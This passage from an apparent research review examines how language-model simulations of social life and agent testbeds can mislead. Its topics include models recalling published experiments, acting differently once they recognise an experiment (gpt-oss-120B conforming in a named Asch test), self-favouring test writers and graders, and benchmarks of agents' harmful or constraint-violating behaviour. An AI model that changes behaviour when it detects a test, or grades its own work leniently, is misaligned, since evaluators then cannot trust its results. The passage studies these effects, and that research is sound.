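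How much it matters whether models recall earlier experiments depends on what a researcher wants to infer. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they do not treat the models as stand-ins for people. A company about to deploy 24 agents that message each other needs to know that they may settle on a shared habit, whatever its source. Recall is a much bigger problem for a sociologist who wants to learn how human conventions form, because the simulation would repeat what sociologists already believe. Barrie and Törnberg point out that prior knowledge can affect people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

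Two later experiments are harder to explain by recall of training text. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the explicit rewards, which are a strong clue that the game is about coordination, and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still settled on one name. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents had to invent words for five unfamiliar objects. Most early attempts failed, but within 200 rounds the group had a single word for each object. The agents could not have recalled these words from their training text because the words were new, but they may still have recalled that groups in such games eventually agree.

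### What happens when the names are shuffled

Bin Tareaf also included a naming game in SILICA. A run counted as reaching a convention once 95 percent of the last 50 interactions matched, which could happen no earlier than the 50th interaction. Six models reached a convention at that point. For the five whose detailed records were kept, the first twenty interactions all matched, always on the first name in the list. Random choice among the ten names would produce a match one time in ten.

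The agents appeared to agree without negotiating, which Bin Tareaf at first attributed to recall. But they had all seen the ten names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Agents that always chose the first name would have matched every time, whether or not they had read about the game.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random ordering. Seven of eight models still reached a convention in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, reached one in only two of three runs and needed at least 14 times as many interactions as before. So most of the models had an ability to negotiate that the shared list had hidden.

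This partly supports Flint Ashery and colleagues, whose experiment had shuffled the list for every player at every interaction. Training also had a large influence, because the five fastest models kept settling on the same name even when it was no longer at the top. But a shared preference for one name does not show that the models learned from published experiments, so the result does not confirm the specific mechanism that Barrie and Törnberg proposed. All the models that reached a convention did so faster than the classic simulation of the game, which uses simple rules and takes a median of 2,076 interactions, and the quickest were about 28 times faster.

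SILICA matched human behavior less closely on minorities than on conventions. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and all seven estimates fell outside the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Two models tipped at 20 percent, and the other five needed a minority of at least 30 percent.

### Remembered fairness

In the ultimatum game, recall is easier to detect. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, although rejection normally leaves both players with nothing. A model's rejections of such offers may reflect some form of concern for fairness, or may just repeat a well-known finding. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who rejects receives 40 points. A responder maximizing points should now reject any offer below 40, including offers in the thirties, which a responder reproducing the human result would accept.

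R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before answering, was the only one of the twelve models to put its threshold where the new payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two other models raised their thresholds part of the way, and two lowered theirs.

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of recall. It had no threshold in the ordinary game. Under the new rules, which gave it 40 points for refusing, it rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to the human one, which made no sense with these payoffs. Other models seemed not to respond to the situation at all. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points under the new ones.

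Qwen3-32B did something similar in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always paid more. It cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting late gains nothing under these payoffs, so the model was probably reproducing how these games usually end.

These results support Barrie and Törnberg's general warning. They are less of a problem for the naming-game study, because Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game without a famous answer to avoid recall. In their reply, they mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their ultimatum-game choices. Recall seems to be the biggest problem when the published result is a specific number or sequence that a model can repeat. The kitchen firm's receipt rule has no famous result of that kind, but "the boss gets an exception"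 is a familiar enough story to have a similar effect. A builder could test this by making exceptions costly, for instance by having the tax office fine the firm for each missing receipt, and seeing whether the bookkeeper still grants them.

### When the experiment is recognizable

People may change their behavior once they work out what an experimenter expects. Psychologists call the cues that reveal those expectations "demand characteristics". In 1959 the psychologist Martin Orne reported an effect that appeared only among participants who could state the experiment's hypothesis.

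Language models' training data includes accounts of many of psychology's best-known experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group about a third of the time. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated the experiment with three open models and five scripted peers who wrote wrong answers into a shared transcript. The prompt called this a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in some runs and just a group task in others. Bose also varied the material, using either the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols.

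| Model | Lines, experiment not named | Lines, experiment named | Symbols, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the model went along with the group's wrong answer. Without the name, none of the three models conformed meaningfully. With the name, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed more than twice as often as people do. In some transcripts it stated the correct answer and then said it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines.

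When the simulation was not announced as a conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave no sign that it would follow mistaken colleagues on an easy question. Real offices have no such announcement either. A researcher who ran only the named version would conclude that the model gives in to social pressure, and would be wrong about both people and the agent.

The experiment does not quite prove that recognition caused the change because, as Bose says, the word "conformity" may work as an instruction to conform. Mislabeling the task, for example as a study of some other bias, would help settle this, but Bose has not yet run that version.

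Replacing the lines with symbols gives some evidence that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, was recalling the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and described the participant as warm and cooperative, the model conformed on 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent with symbols. A general tendency to please the group should have produced a smaller drop. The comparison is imperfect because the symbols were harder for the models than the lines.

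Other effects didn't follow the pattern. gpt-oss-120B never showed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, even when the prompt named it. The framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains but a gamble when it is described in terms of losses, appeared only when the prompt named it, and was larger in an invented scenario than in the famous one. The model can't have been repeating a memorized figure for the invented scenario, although it may have learned in general what such an experiment should show. So naming an experiment sometimes produces the expected behavior, but not always.

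### How common are these faults?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits how often researchers guard against problems like these. The name is an acronym of six requirements for simulations that make claims about human society. The audit covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers, of which 27 are about how norms, institutions and culture emerge.

| Principle | What a simulation should do | All studies that meet it | Studies of emerging norms that meet it |
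|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give the agents different backgrounds | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Interaction | Let agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| Memory | Let agents retain and update what they have experienced | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Minimal control | Avoid telling agents to show the behavior under study | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Unawareness | Keep agents from working out the purpose | 37.7% | 40.0% |
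| Realism | Compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% | 24.0% |

Of the studies, 91.1 percent broke at least one principle, and only 14, or 2.4 percent, clearly met all six. The rest gave too little detail to judge. The percentages in the table exclude missing information, so the true rates are probably lower.

The 91 percent figure overstates the problem, because a study fails if it misses any one of six requirements, and some simulations deliberately leave out memory or varied backgrounds to isolate a mechanism. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts that these simple simulations are useful as long as nobody presents them as evidence about people. The low rate for realism is more worrying, because three-quarters of the assessable studies of emerging norms made no adequate comparison with human data.

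To measure awareness, the audit tested whether six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could infer each study's purpose from its instructions. They were right in 65.2 percent of cases overall, and in about 84 percent for strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In an earlier pilot with older models, the average was 50.8 percent. Newer models are probably better at this, but the pilot covered different studies, so its average isn't directly comparable with the overall rate in the audit.

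A model that can identify an experiment when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. Bose's unnamed version used the textbook Asch task, which a large model could probably have identified, yet none of the agents conformed. In SILICA, whether a model could name the game did not predict its behavior. The 65 percent is therefore the share of simulations open to this problem, not the share of results it has spoiled.

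The audit also found that 50.6 percent of prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. Language models made these judgments too. This share may be somewhat too high, because in an earlier round of the audit, models were more likely than human reviewers to treat an ordinary personality description as steering.

### Five experiments run again

*The PIMMUR Principles* gives more direct evidence by repeating five published simulations and then correcting their faults. In the first, 30 agents passed fake news to each other, and the original prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. By the end, 56.1 percent believed the news. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the share fell to 32.8 percent, so much of the supposed social effect had come from one passage in the prompt.

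The second was a game of telephone, in which each agent passed a message to the next. The original prompt asked agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that request, messages drifted considerably faster. Both experiments are convincing because the researchers changed only one instruction in each and also tested its opposite.

The third concerned social balance, the theory that groups of three tend toward stable patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Agents who knew who liked whom reached a balanced pattern in 60.7 percent of runs, and some cited the theory in their reasoning. When they had different personalities and had to work out the relationships from conversation, they reached one in 34.4 percent. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes most of the drop to the agents no longer recognizing the theory. But having to work out the relationships also makes the task harder,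 so the agents might have reached balance less often even if they had never heard of the theory.

The fourth tested the herd effect, the tendency to adopt a majority's answer. Agents followed the majority less when they had to work out its answer from a discussion than when the prompt reported how many others had chosen each answer. In the fifth, new members of a network chose friends either from a list showing how many friends each person had or from impressions formed in conversation. In an initial analysis, the networks formed from impressions were closer to the pattern in Twitter data, where a few people have very many connections. Correcting a fault may therefore also make a simulation more realistic.

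These re-runs used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But the first two faults are easy to repeat in a testbed for agents. If the sales manager's persona includes "expects special treatment", the simulated manager will expect it. That is acceptable in a test of whether the agent resists, but it is a mistake to report the manager's behavior as a finding about offices.

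### Whose norms does the generator write?

A model that generates a simulated workplace also has to supply its norms, usually without instructions. These include whether a junior bookkeeper may refuse a senior manager directly or should leave the refusal to the owner, and whether a 480-dollar dinner is an ordinary courtesy to a client or close to a bribe. Such norms differ between countries, trades and even neighboring firms, and a one-line request for a small company doesn't specify them.

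Comparing a model with the usual human data would not reveal a cultural bias in its simulated norms. Bin Tareaf notes that the experiments behind SILICA's human data mostly took place at universities in Europe, North America and Israel. Studies in other cultures have found that the same measures vary substantially, most clearly in what people offer and reject in the ultimatum game. So a model that matched all of SILICA's human data would resemble a narrow group of people, and one that didn't might be closer to people elsewhere.

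In a summary of earlier research, Flint Ashery and colleagues write that attempts to measure human norms in language models and to train models to follow them have had mixed results. They add that agents struggle to represent several cultures. The language of the request can also matter, as it did when Kilaru and colleagues asked for friendships in Hindi.

A test of an agent can go wrong by treating the generator's idea of good manners as the correct answer. Suppose the generator assumes that a competent bookkeeper refuses openly and at once. An agent that quietly asks the owner to speak to the manager would lose points, even if most bookkeepers in the country where it will work would do the same. Before writing the scoring rules, the builders can check the assumption by showing the claim and several possible responses to bookkeepers from the places where they plan to use the agent. If the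 bookkeepers disagree, a single right answer would reflect only the generator's assumption.

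## Does a test written by a model favor that model?

If a generator's scoring rules reward a bookkeeper who refuses openly, an agent based on the same model is likely to refuse openly too, and to score well for it. The agent may be no better than its rivals at handling real claims. Circularity of this sort can take three forms:

- **Home advantage:** The tested agent is based on the model that wrote the world, and the world suits it.
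- **Self-certification:** A model vouches for the realism of its own world. If it writes ledgers in which no receipt is ever missing, it will probably rate such ledgers as realistic.
- **Shared assumption:** All available models make the same mistake about offices, so changing the generator doesn't remove the mistake.

Researchers can look for home advantage by having a second model write a firm too. If an agent wins in the firm its own model wrote and loses in the other, authorship is probably affecting the scores. This comparison doesn't detect self-certification, because the scores measure how the agents did in each firm, not whether either firm resembles a real one. It also doesn't detect an assumption that both models share, such as that ledgers are flawless, because both firms are then unrealistic in the same way.

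A second model can also review the first model's firm for realism, but it will miss any mistakes both models make. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which tests how models respond to people who need support, had two judge models screen its generated scenarios for implausible details. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of workplace decisions, had people rate realism instead. They gave an average of 4.0 out of 5 to its main scenarios, in which one option would harm someone, and 3.4 to its control scenarios. Using human raters avoids having models certify their own work, but the ratings still only show that the scenarios look realistic (face validity).

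### The marks a generator leaves

A model can have an advantage in simulations it wrote only if simulations by different authors differ in ways that affect how the agents perform. Language models' writing has recognizable features, although several models share some of them.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts asked only for a story. At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. Half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name that was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

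The Allen Institute publishes its model's training data, and Hamilton and Mimno found the eleven words in only 3.8 percent of the stories from the later stages of training, so the models hadn't just read many stories about lighthouses. What a model writes can differ greatly from what it has read, and a model that has read millions of real office emails won't necessarily write a representative simulation of an office.

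Models also repeat plots. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. In a wider set of stories, GPT-4 and Llama 3 often repeated their own plot elements and sometimes used the same ones as each other, but they rarely reproduced those of human authors.

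Each continuation seems fine by itself, and only someone who reads many of them will notice the repetition. The same could happen with simulated sales managers. If half of them respond to a refusal by thanking the bookkeeper for being careful, a hundred tests contain far fewer than a hundred different situations. The agent's average score is then less reliable than an average from a hundred different situations would be.

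Other marks distinguish one family of models from another. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to invent experts, using 30 prompts for each version. The expert was named Elena Vasquez in 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and Aris Thorne in 93 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. OpenAI's models had a much weaker tendency to use the name Elara Voss. These habits can fade in later versions. Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers.

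A model's default choice of name does no harm in a test about receipts. But a family of models may also have less visible defaults, such as how the managers they write react to being refused, and these could favor an agent from the same family. If newer versions stop using a name, that doesn't show that the other defaults have changed.

Researchers disagree about how alike different models are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety.

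Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither study collected human answers, so nobody knows how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which is encouraging for anyone building a testbed.

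Generated records tend to be too tidy. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared simulated group chats with human ones and found the simulated chats polite, uniform and overly coherent, with too many participants in prestigious jobs. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests agents for harmful behavior, describes generated scenarios as often shallow and lacking in variety. It therefore built each scenario from separate parts, such as a role, a set of tools and a memory, but some results were still redundant or inconsistent.

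### Personas that drift

Builders often ask a generator to add detail to a persona so that the simulated person seems less like an entry in a database. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to the results. They started with 1,000 people from each American state, whose age, sex, race and state came from census data. Six open models then expanded these records to varying degrees:

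| Type of persona | What the model added |
|---|---|
| Census record | Nothing |
| Table of facts | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, mostly from fixed lists |
| Table with opinions | Political affiliation, leisure preferences and similar traits, in its own words |
| Free description | A full portrait of the person |

A model then answered questions as each of these people, including whom they would vote for. Li and colleagues report a simulation of the 2024 presidential election in which Llama 3.1 70B both expanded the personas and answered for them. Answers based on the census records alone came closest to the real result. As the model added more detail, the simulated electorate moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although those results were probably in the models' training data.

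The personas also became more cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were prominent in the free descriptions, while hardship was largely absent. The personas increasingly preferred a car that was better for the environment to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these consumer questions, so only the direction of the change is clear.

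Such personas reduce the differences between groups. If every state votes the same way, the simulation has lost the disagreement a pollster would want to study. The bias further exaggerates the role of politics in simulated friendships. A test that gives an agent cheerful, public-spirited colleagues might never include a resentful employee who tries to get around the receipt rule.

Li and colleagues also had each model answer for personas that the other models had written. The leftward drift remained, so comparing these generators with one another would not have exposed it, whereas comparing them with the real election results did. One further model, Yi-34B, leaned right, so the drift is common but not universal.

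Generated characters can also be too alike even when the facts about them differ. *Synonymix* (2026) describes generated life stories whose facts varied but whose structure and style were remarkably similar. Several featured a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. When the builders then asked the model for less probable stories, the results had similar stylistic patterns.

### Two older problems

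Human authors also leave patterns in the tests they write. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied collections of sentence pairs in which a program had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentences. In one collection, a simple program that saw only those sentences gave the right answer about 67 percent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. One reason was that workers often used words like "nobody" and "never" when writing contradictions.

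Researchers call such accidental clues annotation artifacts. In a testbed, an agent might identify improper claims from the urgent tone of the manager's message, without checking the receipt. The presence of artifacts doesn't prove that a particular agent relies on them. A builder can test this by hiding the receipts and the rule from the agent and checking whether it still picks out the improper claims.

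Model collapse is a different problem that arises in training. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each new model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear and the output eventually degenerates. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human data in the training set can prevent this. Testing an agent in an invented firm doesn't train it, so the test can't cause collapse. The risk would arise if developers trained agents on invented firms, had those agents write the next firms, and repeated the process without real data.

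### When a model writes the test and grades it

The most detailed measurements of how much a test favors the model that wrote it come from translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a test by writing 200 texts in a given language. All three models translated the texts, and the model that wrote them graded every translation from 1 to 6. The main experiments tested translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from.

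Self-bias, in this study, is the difference between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the tests that the other models created:

self-bias of model *i* = *r*(*i*, *i*) − [1 ÷ (*n* − 1)] × Σ *r*(*i*, *o*)

Here *r*(*i*, *o*) is the average rank of model *i* on the test by model *o*, with 1 as the best rank. The sum runs over the other models, and *n* is the number of models. A negative value means that the model ranks itself more favorably than the others rank it. These are the average ranks for translation into English:

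| Who wrote and graded the test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.22** | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | **1.22** | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test, so someone choosing a translator would have picked a different model with each test. Claude came last on the other two tests, which gave it a self-bias of 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language showed self-bias, and the exception was Gemini with Kurdish.

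The formula doesn't measure how far a model's ranking of itself is from the truth. The other two models also favor themselves, which lowers their rivals' rankings and widens the gap. Xu and colleagues therefore call their figure a measure of relative self-preference.

Further experiments separated the effects of writing and grading by having the models do only one of the two jobs. When a model only wrote the texts, an unrelated scoring program graded the translations. When it only graded, the texts came from a collection written by people.

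| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models had significantly more self-bias when they both wrote the texts and did the grading than when they only wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound each other. The table supports this only partly, because Gemini and GPT had even more self-bias as graders of human texts. The texts were different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the bias in these two models may well come from grading, and having another author write the test might not have reduced it much.

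Writing the texts can help a model in at least two ways. First, it may avoid whatever it can't translate. When the models had to supply a translation along with each text, they wrote texts that were easier for them to translate. Second, it may handle its own quirks better than other models do. In the low-resource languages, Gemini got stuck repeating the same phrase in 22.3 percent of its texts, and it was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up these repetitions in translation.

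More varied texts partly cure the problem. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 that most resembled the model's other texts and the 50 that least resembled them. With the outside scoring program as grader, self-bias was weaker on the more varied texts:

| Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

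When the models also did the grading, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.400 to −0.250 with varied texts, but Claude's shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT's hardly changed. All three still favored themselves, probably in part because varied texts don't stop a model from grading its own work more favorably.

A biased test can still be useful if the differences in ability are large enough. The same three models agreed on how to rank three weaker open models as translators from Bemba. A developer could therefore learn from a self-written test that one agent is far worse than another, but shouldn't use it to choose between two of similar ability.

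### Mistakes in the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measure self-bias against tests that people wrote, instead of against the opinions of other models. They first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, which allows for differences in difficulty between tests. Self-bias is then

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-made test

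In this definition, a positive self-bias means the model has an advantage on its own test. Suppose a model scores 66 percent on its own test, where the reference models average 60, and 50 percent on the human-made test, where the reference models average 50 too. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Some had a negative bias, apparently because they had seen the human-made questions in training and did unusually well on them. A human-made test is therefore not always a neutral standard.

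To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

| Possible cause | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The model's choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The model's answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key mattered by far the most. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test and gets a point for it, while another model that answers correctly loses the point.

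The paper's remedy, also called SILENCER, has the generators combine their ideas for topics, paraphrase each other's questions and help correct each other's answers. It then pools the tests, giving less weight to those whose results disagree with the pool. In mathematics, the mutual corrections lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the corrected tests lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with results on the human-made test rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

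Pooling works largely because each generator writes only a small part of the final test. It can't remove a mistake that every generator makes. Weighting by agreement could increase the effect of a shared mistake, because a generator that avoided it would disagree with the pool and get less weight.

These results suggest looking for home advantage in an office simulation's judgment calls. AutoBuddy-Bench calculates its answers with code, which should keep a model's arithmetic mistakes out of the answer key. But code can't determine whether a good bookkeeper would hold a claim, pay it and flag it, or ask the owner. If the model that generates the test decides, an agent based on the same model has a good chance of agreeing.

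### From translation to office life

The same bias may affect English-language office worlds, but this is only an inference. In the translation study, self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also had the models write, answer and grade general chat prompts. With English prompts, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, and about −0.2 for GPT. Korean prompts gave similar results.

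Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that models write more varied text in languages they know well, so the text has fewer features particular to the model. Another reason may be that easy tasks leave little room for bias. In a trial with Chinese and English, nearly all the translations got close to full marks. An office test doesn't require a language that models write poorly, such as Bemba, but it also has no obvious perfect score, and its right answers may depend much more on judgment. The advantage to the model that wrote the test could therefore be smaller or larger than in translation.

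Tests of agents so far suggest that self-favoring judges are not always a serious problem. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which measures how well models can commit crimes in a simulated world, compared four judges on the same 374 turns and found no sign that any of them favored agents from its own company. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) normally excludes a model's judgments of itself, but including them would have changed the verdict in only 6 of 318 runs and left the ranking of models the same. The verdict was the median of four judges, which limited the influence of any one biased judge. OfficeTown, which GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged, doesn't have that protection.

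No study appears to have fully tested whether models have an advantage in social scenarios they wrote themselves. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* comes closest. It covers seven topics with 30 scenarios each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four topics, and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. Each family of tested models behaved in its own characteristic way across all seven topics, whichever model wrote the scenarios.

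This is some evidence that authorship didn't determine the results. But no topic had scenarios by both authors, so differences between topics could have masked an effect of authorship. People also wrote the scoring criteria, which removes one likely way for a model to gain an advantage on its own test. The result therefore provides little evidence about testbeds where the model that generates the scenarios also writes the scoring criteria.

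ManagerBench's structure is better suited to testing this. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote 440 scenarios to the same specifications. Splitting the tested models' scores by which model wrote the scenario would show whether each does better on its own scenarios. This wouldn't cover live conversation, where a simulated user may give one agent advantages that a fixed scenario can't.

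### Swapping the worlds

The cleanest way to measure home advantage is a crossed design, in which every agent works in every generator's world. Suppose models A and B each write a version of the kitchen firm from the same specification. Agents based on the two models then handle the expense claims in both firms, and a program scores them out of 100. The numbers are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
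|---|---|---|---|
| World written by A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| World written by B | 72 | 74 | −2 |

A's mean lead across the two worlds is (10 − 2)/2 = 4 points. The home advantage is half the difference between the two leads, or (10 − (−2))/2 = 6 points, so A's lead is 6 points above the mean in its own world and 6 points below it in B's. A developer who tested only in A's world would have reported a 10-point lead for A, and one who tested only in B's world would have recommended B.

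The home advantage of 6 is an average over the two agents. We can't tell from this design whether each gains 6 points at home, or A gains 12 and B gains nothing. Comparing A's score of 80 in its own world with its 72 in B's doesn't settle this, because A's world might be easier. Adding worlds written by other models would help, as long as those models aren't closely related to either agent.

The builders need many firms from each generator, and repeated runs in each firm, before they can attribute the 6 points to authorship. If they use only one firm from each generator, the one that A wrote might happen to contain many long spreadsheets, which agent A reads well, while A's next firm might contain hardly any. They also need to measure the effect again for other models, which may react differently to the same change, as models did to persona formats in the prisoner's dilemma.

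Now suppose both generators assume that every past claim has its receipt. This makes the work easier than in a real firm, and adds 10 points to every score:

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| World written by A, without the fault | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| World written by A, with the fault | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| World written by B, without the fault | 62 | 64 | −2 |
| World written by B, with the fault | 72 | 74 | −2 |

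The mean lead is 4 and the home advantage is 6 with or without the fault. The researchers see only the higher scores, so they can't tell that both agents would score 10 points lower in a realistic firm.

A shared fault can also favor one agent. Suppose tidy ledgers add 15 points to agent A's score in both worlds but only 10 to agent B's. Without the fault, A would score 65 and 57, and B would score 60 and 64. A's mean lead would be −1 instead of 4, making B the better agent, but the home advantage would still be 6. Swapping the generators corrects for which one wrote the world, but not for errors they all share.

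### Mistakes that models share

Shared mistakes are common enough to take seriously. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using only the best models as generators may therefore make shared mistakes more likely.

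Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people can also find one wrong answer more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, if the generator, the judge and the agent in a testbed all choose the same wrong answer, the agent gets full marks.

Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when a judge marks other models against its own answers. The judge gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own company, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It gave stronger models too little credit, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Such a judge could therefore penalize an agent for understanding an office better than the judge does.

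Different models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same events and in the same direction. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but overlapping training data and similar training methods might explain it.

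Models might share an assumption about how readily people cooperate. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which people cooperate only when they believe it will benefit them, while the model always cooperates. It attributes the difference to training that rewards helpful behavior. If every generator wrote staff who always cooperate, changing generators would never produce a department that withholds information from another. But the prisoner's dilemma results show that some models hardly ever cooperate, so not all models share this assumption.

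A model that differs from the rest can therefore be a useful generator, even if it's no more accurate. Yi-34B was wrong about American voters too, but its rightward lean showed that the leftward drift depended on the choice of model. If no model differs, the builders need evidence that didn't come from a language model. For the receipt rule, they could count the missing receipts in a few real firms' ledgers, change the invented ledgers to match, and run the same agents again.

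## Do simulated users test an agent as real people would?

Researchers can check a simulated user by replacing it with a real person, keeping the agent and the task the same, and seeing whether the agent performs equally well. Several teams have done this, mostly with customer service tasks.

### A customer with a hidden goal

The most common setting is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 165 tasks. The agent works for an invented online shop or airline, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 and realizes that the card has only $1,131 of credit left. The customer wants to split the payment between two cards. If that's impossible, the customer would like to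 cancel just the most expensive item, or failing that, switch everything to the cheapest versions, and as a last resort, cancel the whole order.

A test runs like this:

1. The simulated customer writes an opening message.
2. The agent answers, looks things up and makes changes, and the conversation continues until the customer sends a stop signal.
3. A program compares the final database with the one correct final state, and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer was supposed to get.

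The agent passes only if it gets both right. A program does the scoring, so a judge's self-bias can't affect the result, but the simulated customer still can. If the customer forgets about the cheaper versions and cancels the order, the database ends up wrong and the agent fails.

Builders look for mistakes of this kind. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor, reports that the simulated customer made errors in 40 percent of retail conversations and 47 percent of airline ones. Errors made the task impossible in 12 percent of the retail conversations and 13 percent of the airline ones. In a new telecom setting that gives the customer much less freedom, 16 percent of conversations had errors, and 6 percent had errors that made the task impossible. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later version, found errors that could spoil the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. Simulated customers can therefore follow their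 scripts quite reliably, but these audits don't compare them with people.

### Putting people in the customer's place

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Each person did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 people.

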